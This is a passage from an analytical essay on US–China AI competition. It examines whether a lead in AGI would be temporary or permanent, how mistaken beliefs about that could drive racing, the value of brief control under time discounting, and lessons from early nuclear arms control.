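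In a policy paper that May, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead so that they can shape the rules and norms for AI. This argument is about influence during an important period and doesn't require a permanent lead. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports that the paper cites a forecast that Huawei's total computing capacity will fall from 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2% in 2027. Yet Chinese laboratories have stayed close to the frontier, which the paper attributes partly to smuggled chips and the use of American computing power abroad.

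Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his insistence that the United States will stay ahead of China. They also quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who in August 2026 called for measures to speed up American innovation and slow down geopolitical rivals. Neither man indicated how long the winner would stay ahead. Aschenbrenner was more definite in 2024, when he wrote in Situational Awareness that being months behind on AGI "could mean being permanently left behind". He concluded that arms control would be very unstable, because each side would fear that the other was about to break out of the agreement and race ahead.

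These statements are poor evidence of how long a lead would last, though they are better evidence of what governments are hearing. Several come from people asking the government for stricter export controls or other help against competitors, which gives them a reason to make the stakes sound high.

### Whether a mistaken belief could cause a race

In both models, the risks rivals take depend on how long they believe control would last. If five teams wrongly think that the first to succeed will rule for ever, they take the same risks as if it were true. They might learn that the lead was temporary only after one of them had caused a disaster.

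A rival may also see a plan for dominance where there isn't one. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated AlphaGo's abilities as an extension of American state power, although a private company, DeepMind, had built the Go-playing program. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could easily disagree about who was ahead. They acknowledge that espionage might make any advantage short-lived and that fears of a first strike might be unjustified, but such fears could still make states quick to attack in a crisis.

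A race still isn't inevitable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that a country's rivals are substantially less likely to race if it doesn't race itself. They cite a finding that neither China's public rhetoric nor the available evidence on its investment showed it racing to AGI. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still thought China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, American talk of permanent victory could help push China into racing. But secret programmes leave little public evidence, and a country that held back because it misjudged its rival could lose a lead that would have lasted.

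In Sytsma's economic account, a government that mistakes a temporary lead for a self-reinforcing one will overreact, while one that makes the opposite mistake may miss its chance to respond. Given how much racing could reduce safety, a government should want good evidence that a rival's lead would last before it decides it must win the race.

### What a temporary say could still achieve

Brief control of AI could still be worth a great deal if it shaped what came next. Suppose a company has ten years in control and a 1% chance of securing something equally valuable for the rest of the next million years. To someone who doesn't discount the future, the ten years are worth 10 and the lasting effect is worth about 10,000. To someone who discounts at 3% a year, the ten years are worth about 8.5 and the lasting effect only about 0.25. So showing that control would be temporary doesn't necessarily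 reduce the stakes much for the people most interested in permanent control.

The company would, however, need to know which way its influence would push events. If it were as likely to entrench something it hated as something it wanted, even a large lasting effect would add nothing to the value of winning. If control were temporary, the losers might also get chances to shape the future later. The case for racing therefore requires the winner's early choices to have lasting and reasonably predictable effects, and to matter more than the choices of whoever comes next.

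Writing lasting rules is one way to have such effects. Aschenbrenner wants an alliance of democracies to use its lead to enforce safety norms on everyone else, and says the United States did something similar with nuclear weapons. But the Soviet Union rejected the American Baruch Plan of 1946. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which did last, came in 1968, almost two decades after the American monopoly ended, and the United States had to draft it with the Soviet Union.
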